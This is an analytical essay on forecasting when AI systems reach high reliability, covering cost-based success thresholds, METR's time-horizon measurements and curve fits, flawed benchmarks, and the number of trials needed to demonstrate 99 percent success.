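A threshold can also reflect how much a failure loses compared with what a success gains. Suppose a success gains G and a failure loses L. A machine that succeeds with probability p gains pG and loses (1 − p)L on average, so it is worth using only if p is greater than L/(G + L). The break-even point is 50 percent if a failure loses as much as a success gains, 80 percent if it loses four times as much, and 99 percent if it loses 99 times as much.

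This compares using the machine with leaving the work undone. If a person could do the work instead with probability h of success, and using the machine would save S per task, the machine is the better choice once p exceeds h − S/(G + L). For example, if a success is worth $100, a failure costs $400 and the machine saves $50 per task, a machine could replace a person who succeeds 95 percent of the time once its own success rate exceeded 85 percent.

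A job with many steps needs a much higher success rate on each step. If a job has 100 steps and fails when any one of them fails, a 99 percent success rate per step gives a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of finishing. Finishing half the time would require 99.3 percent per step, and finishing 99 percent of the time would require 99.99 percent. At 80 percent per step, even a ten-step job would succeed only 11 percent of the time.

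The calculation assumes that failures are independent and can't be repaired. A machine that caught and fixed nine out of ten of its own mistakes would in effect succeed at 99.9 percent of steps, and would finish the 100-step job about 90 percent of the time. So we can't work out how reliable a machine will be on a long job from its success rate on single steps alone.

The case for a high threshold is strongest when nobody checks the work. The METR author thinks that tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone reviews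 its output, but is not acceptable working alone. They also cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, compared with which 99 percent is a very low standard.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins and running more trials where mistakes have worse consequences. Testers who see a score of 94 percent before setting a minimum can easily persuade themselves that 90 percent was always enough.

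A very low success threshold can be enough for imitation when failures do little harm to the imitator. A swindler who sends 10,000 messages loses almost nothing when one recipient detects the fraud, and a machine that convinced one recipient in a hundred would still produce 100 victims. But a business that wanted a machine to impersonate its owner in 100 phone calls without being caught once would need a success rate well above 99 percent. A forecast of harm from impersonation should therefore use a much lower threshold than a forecast of when machines can reliably stand in for people, and its date will probably be earlier.

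### Why testers report 50 percent

METR reports time horizons at 50 and 80 percent but not at 99, which it says would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

A time horizon, the task length at which the success rate falls to a given level, can also be estimated more precisely at 50 percent than at 99 percent. The success rate changes quickly with task length around 50 percent, so a small error in the measured rate barely changes the estimate. The same error changes the estimate a lot around 99 percent, where the curve is almost flat.

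On the logistic curve that METR uses, the number of trials needed to locate the point where the success rate is p with a given precision is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), if testers run them at the right task length. This expression equals 4 at 50 percent, 6.25 at 80 percent and about 101 at 99 percent. The 99 percent point therefore takes about 25 times as many trials to locate as the 50 percent point, and the 80 percent point takes about 1.6 times as many.

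Even the 80 percent figure is shaky in practice. In a March analysis, METR (2026) left out the roughly 15 percent of its tasks that are public. For most models, the 50 percent horizon stayed about the same, but 80 percent horizons moved more, and most recent models' horizons fell. The January post, which calls the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought", explains that METR fits a single curve with two parameters to each model's results. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are therefore not fully independent, and a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon.

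Ease of measurement is a good reason to use 50 percent when comparing models or tracking progress, but it doesn't show that a machine is ready for any particular use at that threshold. According to the January post, a 50 percent horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the AI.

### Right once and right every time

A success rate from single attempts may not show how consistently a machine succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore measures reliability as the share of tasks an agent completes on every repeated run, and counts tasks it completes only sometimes separately.

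*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of the same problem that differ in details such as names or layout. The team ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without search or other tools.

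The main measure is the chance that a model answers correctly all 16 times when given each of the four versions four times. This is very strict. If a model is right in five of its six runs on one version, the chance that four runs picked at random from those six are all correct is only one in three, and the model must also be right all four times on each of the other three versions.

The table compares this score with single-try accuracy for the five best models and for Claude Opus 5.5, which came twelfth. The last column shows what the score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

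| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time. That drop is large, but much smaller than independent errors would have caused, because the errors cluster on particular questions. With few exceptions, GPT-6.2 Astra either always solved a question or never did, so a user who got a right answer from it once would very probably get another to the same question.

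If a machine always fails at the same 1 percent of tasks and never at the others, a job made of 100 different tasks picked at random still succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. But a job that repeats one task 100 times either always succeeds or always fails, and someone can find out which by trying it.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so everyday error rates are probably lower than these. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the text-only results are more relevant to a typed conversation. On text-only families, the nine best models were right all 16 times in 83 to 97 percent of cases.

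Rabanser and colleagues are more pessimistic about progress. They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose considerably. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks: general assistance that involves browsing the web and handling files, and airline customer service. They ran each task five times and also tried rephrasing the instructions and making tools fail.

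Their measures are not thresholds, however. Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They designed it to separate reliability from ability, so an agent can get much better at its work without scoring higher on consistency.

Kelly and colleagues' score does rise with ability, and it has risen quickly, from 49.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 percent for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. This kind of score is more useful for judging when a machine will reach a given level of reliability, though success on short questions doesn't guarantee success on long tasks.

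### Whether people reach 99 percent

People often score below 99 percent themselves. Kelly and colleagues gave the original question from each family to four people and dropped every family whose question fewer than three of them solved. A single person was right 80.3 percent of the time before this filter, and 90.8 percent of the time on the families in the final exam. The five best models all scored above 90.8 percent on a single try. The research organisation Epoch AI cites a human score of about 73 percent on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes each.

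If 99 percent means "as good as a human", many humans would fail. But these figures probably understate what careful people can do. Kelly and colleagues' raters had no calculators and typically spent about a minute on a question, and nobody tested whether they would get 16 out of 16 right. People also check one another's work. If three raters were each right 90.8 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right 97.6 percent of the time.

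Human error is a good reason not to require 99 percent success from a machine that only has to resemble a person, but a weaker reason to accept less from a machine that works alone. A job that can tolerate only one failure in 10,000 has the same requirement whether a person or a machine does it, and employers usually don't leave such a job to one person without a second check.

### Ceilings

On some tests, no system can score 99 percent without cheating, because the answer key has errors or the grading rejects correct work. Recent audits show how common this is.

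The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and three experts reviewed each one before the benchmark was released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and 59.4 percent had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. That makes about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. A system that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

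OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4 percent were broken, and human engineers found 34.1 percent.

Audits of other kinds of benchmark have found similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard academic questions, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions more closely. *SALUS* (2026) reports on a random sample from BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries. Rabanser and colleagues dropped almost half of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark,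 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

| Benchmark | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 often-failed problems of 500 | 59% flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 27% or 34% broken |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 27% sound as released, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 99 | 16% with wrong or unphysical answers |
| BIRD | 200 | 34% wrong |
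| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 48% with errors |

These rates don't directly give the highest possible score, because models can still pass some flawed items. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro accept incomplete fixes, and the best models score 80.3 percent even though about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A model may also have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included details of the software's later release notes. A score of 99 percent on a benchmark like this would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the answers.

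Errors in a benchmark undermine a fixed threshold more than a ranking. Zhai and colleagues found that correcting such errors raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and that correcting them raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. A forecast of when a model would reach a fixed score could have been wrong by months because of these errors.

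Removing the errors can mean discarding many questions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 complete families of easy questions and kept 136. Of the 179 they dropped, 115 failed a quality check for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults. The METR author thinks a 99 percent time horizon could be measured only if far fewer than 1 percent of tasks were faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98 percent, METR would estimate all their 99 percent horizons as zero, however good the models were.

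Judges in Turing-style tests sometimes mistake real people for machines, which limits how high a pass rate we can expect from a machine. A person who convinces 67 percent of judges has about a 2 percent chance of convincing ten in a row. To reach 99 percent with those judges, a machine would have to seem more human than people do. Jones and Bergen also expect that as judges come to think more highly of AI, they will misidentify real people more often. If so, the human baseline will fall as machines improve, and a fixed pass rate of 80 or 99 percent will get harder to reach over time.

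Reliability levels have ceilings too. Under some rules, such as one requiring a win rate not significantly below 50 percent, a perfect imitator passes 95 percent of the time. A machine cannot reach 99 percent under such a rule through better imitation alone. It would have to convince judges more often than a perfect imitator does.

### How much evidence a number needs

To show that a machine succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, testers have to rule out the possibility that it is slightly worse and got lucky. A machine with a true success rate of exactly 99 percent gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that probability has to be 5 percent or less:

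0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, testers need 299 trials in a row without a failure. If they allow one failure, they have to add the probability of exactly one failure, n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none, 0.99ⁿ. The total first drops below 5 percent at 473 trials. The same calculation works for other success rates.

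| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before they start, testers have to choose how many failures to allow. If they planned 299 trials, saw a failure and carried on to a total of 473, the machine would have two chances to qualify, and their confidence would be lower than 95 percent.

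A machine whose true success rate is above 99 percent may well fail to qualify. At 99.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 trials in a row. At 99.9 percent, the chance is 74 percent, rising to 92 percent if the test instead allows one failure in 473 trials. A forecast of when testers will *show* that a machine has reached 99 percent should therefore be later than a forecast of when it reaches 99 percent.

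The trials also have to be different from one another. Errors cluster by task, so running three tasks 100 times each is closer to 3 trials than to 300. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which agrees with the calculation. The original METR study had only about 170 tasks across all lengths.

A three-party test needs a different calculation, because the target is 50 percent and a machine can score above or below it. Suppose testers want to show that a machine's true win rate is between 45 and 55 percent. They have to rule out rates of 45 percent or lower and rates of 55 percent or higher, each at the 5 percent significance level. Over n games, the standard error of the win rate, its typical random deviation, is about 50/√n percentage points. The measured win rate has to be at least 1.645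 standard errors inside both limits.

With 857 games, the standard error is 1.71 points, so the measured win rate has to fall between about 47.8 and 52.2 percent. A perfect imitator would land in that range 80 percent of the time, which is the usual standard for planning experiments. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 1,300 games, or about 1,100 if testers set a limit on one side only. With 385 games, enough to give an opinion poll a five-point margin of error, a perfect imitator would pass only about a quarter of the time.

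No machine in the published three-party experiments has played anywhere near 857 games.

Showing by repeated trials that a machine passes an entire test 99 percent of the time is even harder, because each trial is a complete test. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet calls for 24 hours of interviews, so 299 trials would take 7,176 hours. For simple pass rules, testers can use a faster method if games are independent and the machine's win rate is the same in all of them. They can play one long series of games, estimate the win rate and calculate from it how often the machine would pass a test of any given length.

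## Dates from trends in success rates

A pass rule and a reliability level define the result being forecast. To predict when it will happen, a forecaster also has to know how fast machines are improving, and the most direct evidence is how often they succeeded on past tests.

### Extrapolating the log-odds

A success rate can't keep rising in a straight line, because it stops at 100 percent. Its log-odds, or logit, have no such limit:

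logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 80 percent, 4.60 at 99 percent and 6.91 at 99.9 percent. If it rises by r a year, going from a success rate of p₁ to p₂ takes

(logit p₂ − logit p₁) / r years.

Suppose the best machine succeeds at 30 percent of a test's tasks one year and 50 percent the next. The logit rises from −0.85 to 0, so r is 0.85. At that pace, the best machine reaches 80 percent after another 1.6 years, 99 percent after 5.4 and 99.9 percent after 8.2. On the invented curve where the odds double every year, r is ln 2, or 0.69.

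The calculation makes sense only if the test stays the same. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use METR's data to plot each AI's predicted log-odds of success against its release date, with separate curves for tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours of human work. The AIs attempted tasks from one set, scored automatically in the same way, so a rising curve means that newer AIs are better at the tasks.

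### Why this fails for Turing-style tests

Jones and Bergen's best GPT-4 pass rates were 49.7 percent in 2023 and 54 percent in 2024. Because the model was the same, the rise came from differences between the experiments or from chance. A logistic curve through the two rates has a growth rate (r) of 0.17 per year and reaches 99 percent around 2050, but that date doesn't reflect any improvement in the model.

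Adding GPT-4.5's 73 percent from 2025 raises r to 0.83 and moves the 99 percent date earlier, to 2029, though that score comes from a three-party test and the earlier ones from two-party tests. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games in the 15-minute replication. The logit is lower at 59 percent than at 73, so the method gives no date when applied to these two scores.

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 percent, an increase of 1.57 in log-odds. On the invented curve, progress in models would take more than two years to produce the same increase.

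Researchers can use ELIZA, a simple program, as a fixed reference point in every study. Llama with the persona prompt scored 0.82 higher in log-odds with judges from Prolific than with students, but subtracting ELIZA's log-odds in each group shrinks the gap to 0.30. This correction removes much of the difference between judges, but not the effect of a prompt that only the newer models received. In a three-party test, judges would pick a perfect imitator as the human 50 percent of the time, so extending a trend line to 99 percent doesn't forecast better imitation.

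To get a usable trend, researchers would have to test every new model with the same design, prompt and pool of judges. METR has done roughly this for software tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, usually about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurement for 29 percent of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

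Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

logit p = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of success. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall when the task length doubles. When t equals h, logit p is 0, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × 2^(−logit p / β).

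METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope, β, at roughly 0.6. At that slope, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, which agrees with the gap in the original paper.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using the dates, so the steady growth it finds is not built into the estimates.

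| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours |
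| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Every row except the last comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the old tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had made recent models' 50 percent horizons up to 20 percent too long, so the figures for 2025 are probably a little high. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

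The doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. It is 197 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, assumed somewhat faster growth than the long-run trend and guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

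By then the tasks were becoming too short to measure the models well. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff thought useful.

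### From a reliability level to a delay

On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of five hours has an 80 percent horizon of one hour. The best model's 50 percent horizon doubles 2.3 times as it grows from one hour to five, so AI reaches 80 percent success on one-hour tasks 2.3 doublings after it reaches 50 percent.

The same reasoning works for any task length and reliability level, provided the curve keeps its shape as it moves towards longer tasks. The 50 and 80 percent horizons in the original paper support this assumption, because they doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. METR expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend but hasn't measured them.

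To get from 80 to 99 percent, a forecaster needs a theory of how success falls off with length. The simplest comes from the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord supposes that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the minutes a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon h as its half-life:

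p = 2^(−t/h), so t = h × log₂(1/p)

An AI with a 50 percent horizon of h completes tasks of that length half the time. A task twice as long is like two of them in a row, so the AI completes it 25 percent of the time. Its horizon at a success rate of p is h × log₂(1/p), which is about a third of h at 80 percent, a seventieth at 99 percent and a seven-hundredth at 99.9 percent. An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes.

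The 50 percent horizon is three times the 80 percent horizon, 70 times the 99 percent horizon and 700 times the 99.9 percent horizon, so closing these gaps takes 1.6, 6.1 and 9.4 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, 80 percent success comes about 11 months after 50 percent, 99 percent after 43 months and 99.9 percent after 66 months. With a doubling time of four months, the delays are 6, 24 and 38 months. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by ten and so adds 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one.

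METR's logistic curve gives longer delays. Going from 50 percent success to a success rate of p takes logit p / β doublings, so with a slope β of 0.6 it takes 2.3 doublings to reach 80 percent, 7.7 to reach 99 percent and 11.5 to reach 99.9 percent. This is the log-odds method with r equal to β divided by the doubling time. The log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise by 1.03 a year if the doubling time is seven months, and by 1.8 if it is four months.

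Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, made a similar calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose curve was a little steeper than average. The model's one-hour horizon fell to 15 minutes at 80 percent success and to less than a minute at 99 percent. Ho called this a naive extrapolation.

### A failure rate that falls during the task

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, already fit human results poorly. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, their success rate would halve with every additional hour and a half, falling to about 0.4 percent at 12 hours (eight half-lives), but it was more than 20 percent.

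Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, the shape value k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an AI that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the correction and put the typical value at about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people. The value for AI had hardly changed as models improved, which supports the assumption that the curve moves without changing shape.

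A failure rate that falls during a task gives an AI a higher success rate than a constant rate would on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon, but a lower one on shorter tasks, because more of the failures come early. The number of doublings is Ord's original number divided by k. With a k of 0.6, reaching 99 percent takes 10.2 doublings instead of 6.1, and an AI with a 12-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 37 seconds. The result is sensitive to k, and a value of 0.8 would reduce the number of doublings to 7.6.

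The reason the failure rate falls is less clear. An AI that gets past the early steps may have understood the task, or may have become better placed to correct mistakes. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that the same pattern appears if the failure rate stays constant within each task and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. After four hours, 6 percent of the attempts at the hard tasks are still running, compared with 84 percent of the attempts at the easy ones. Nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, so the overall failure rate falls even though the rate within each task has not changed.

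Nguyen and Fithian found signs that tasks of the same length are a mixture of ones an AI reliably completes and ones it reliably fails. If METR's repeated attempts were independent and the fitted curves were right, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60 percent of tasks. It does so on 83 percent. Someone who can tell in advance which tasks are easy for the AI could therefore rely on it for those well before it reaches a 99 percent success rate across all tasks of that length.

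### The delay at 99 percent

In its March analysis, METR tried several other curves, including one on which the AI always has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing, however easy the task. The AI can't reach 99.9 percent success on this curve until that minimum falls, no matter how long its 50 percent horizon gets. People also slip up on trivial tasks, perhaps once in 100 or 200 attempts.

The table compares the curves. The second column shows how often the AI succeeds at tasks half as long as its 50 percent horizon. The next three show how many doublings it takes to reach each reliability level, and the last two give the figure for 99 percent in months.

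| Curve | Success at half the horizon | 80% | 99% | 99.9% | 99%, doubling every 7 months | 99%, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 71% | 1.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 43 months | 24 months |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 65% | 2.3 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 54 months | 31 months |
| The same, with a 0.5% floor of failures | 64% | 2.3 | 8.8 | never | 62 months | 35 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 63% | 2.7 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 71 months | 41 months |
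| Logistic, slope 0.4 | 60% | 3.5 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 80 months | 46 months |

The Weibull curve and the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 differ by about one percentage point at half the horizon and by less at twice the horizon, so an experimenter would need thousands of attempts at those task lengths to tell them apart. Their 99 percent horizons are two and a half doublings apart, a difference of 10 months at the faster pace and 18 at the slower one. Actual fits can differ more. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, a difference of 17 months at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one.

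A slope of 0.4 is not extreme either. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR's fit gave that slope for Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour in February 2025. According to the table, AI would reach 99 percent success on one-hour tasks between March 2027 and November 2031. The 2.9-month doubling time that METR measured from 2024 would have moved the constant-failure-rate date up to August 2026. METR's 228 tasks are too few to show whether AI reached 99 percent by then.

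### Whether the data can pick a curve

The logistic curve fits METR's results slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems a more plausible account of how agents fail. Ord's larger conclusion is that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain, which seems right. Most of the evidence for all these curves comes from tasks that a model sometimes fails, but the curves differ most on tasks that it almost never fails.

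The few failures on very easy tasks also disproportionately affect the logistic fit. METR's March analysis changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the 50 percent horizon and lowered the 80 percent one.

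Changing the success threshold can reverse the order of two models. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the slope of Opus 4.5's curve was 0.40, and Codex-Max's was 0.58. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon therefore works out at about 26 minutes, compared with 33 for Codex-Max, and its 99 percent horizon at about 6 seconds, compared with 43. A forecaster who calculated 99 percent horizons from each model's own curve would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was a large step backwards.

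Giving all models the same slope is probably safer. In its March analysis, METR found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the other curves it tried. Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but improved on METR's approach by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

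That finding weakens the conversion from doublings to months, because a doubling isn't always the same amount of progress. It affects the log-odds method less when tasks have a fixed length, because the delay then depends only on how fast the log-odds rise, not on how difficulty changes with length.

### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the forecast shifts by the same number of months at any reliability level. An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more at stricter levels, because more doublings remain and the error adds up over each one.

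In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of errors in the human testers' times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make all horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. Accounting for failed human attempts made horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

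The choice of tasks matters more. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131, partly because older models did worse on the new set and newer ones did better. The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by almost a year over the 10.2 doublings needed to reach a 99 percent success rate on the Weibull curve. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

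ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time itself could be wrong. Nobody can test for this bias with the public data.

### The dispute over the 80 percent horizon

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. The post's model gives each task its own difficulty, so one task can be much harder than another of the same length. An 80 percent horizon can then mean either the length at which the AI has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80 percent of all tasks of that length.

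The second definition gives a shorter horizon at 80 percent. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of success at a typical one-hour task (a logit of 1.39), and that half of one-hour tasks are easier than the typical one by 2 in log-odds and half are harder by 2. The AI succeeds at 97 percent of the easier tasks and 35 percent of the harder ones, an average of 66 percent. The tasks must be shorter for the average to reach 80 percent. At 50 percent, the easier tasks raise the average as much as the harder ones lower it, so the two definitions agree.

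Somebody about to hand over a task of unknown difficulty needs the second definition, and nobody in the discussion under the post disputes that. The participants disagree about which of the two METR had been calculating. A METR researcher replied that the ordinary logistic fit pools all tasks of a given length, hard and easy, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. The post's author conceded having been wrong to say that METR used the typical task.

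Estimates of the 80 percent horizon still differ widely. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, while the post's model gave 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for all tasks. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post had treated guesses about how long tasks take people as measurements, which would exaggerate how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

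A tenfold overestimate looks unlikely. Most of the alternative curves in METR's March analysis made the 80 percent horizon longer, by up to a factor of two. However, most recent models' 80 percent horizons got shorter when METR left out the public tasks. An error of a factor of two in either direction is plausible, which would shift the forecast date by one doubling time, or four to seven months.

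### Several trajectories through the same points

All the delays so far assume that the doubling time stays constant. The same LessWrong post fitted four growth curves to METR's data up to GPT-5.2. One has a constant doubling time, two (a quadratic and a power law) allow growth to speed up, and one levels off. They fit about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates for a horizon of one month. It omits the curve that levels off, which almost never reaches one month.

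| Growth | 50 percent | 80 percent, typical task | 80 percent, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

According to the post, its correction to the 80 percent horizon moves dates by no more than about a year, but in its figures the shift is 20 months under a constant doubling time and 11 months under quadratic growth. The correction is the same in both cases, but the extra doublings take less time when growth speeds up. The delays for 99 percent would therefore be shorter than the earlier table shows if growth is accelerating, and longer or infinite if it is levelling off.

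The two trajectories give dates that are further apart for longer tasks. For a 50 percent horizon of 125 years, the post forecasts December 2029 with quadratic growth and July 2032 with a constant doubling time.

The METR researcher pointed out that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that a constant doubling time or a slight acceleration would fit the whole period best. When the post's author added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well. Choosing between them therefore requires an argument about how AI development works, because the existing measurements aren't enough to decide.

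### Tasks of other kinds

METR's horizons describe self-contained software and research tasks that a program can score. According to METR's January post, AI horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer through its screen, partly because the models processed images poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so switching to screen-based tasks can delay a forecast date by as much as raising the success threshold from 50 to 99 percent does under Ord's first model.

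The method doesn't work on some tasks. The January post mentions a set of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should roughly track working time, so a curve of success against job length would presumably be flat and give no horizon. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar trouble with video understanding and with a broad range of economically useful tasks.

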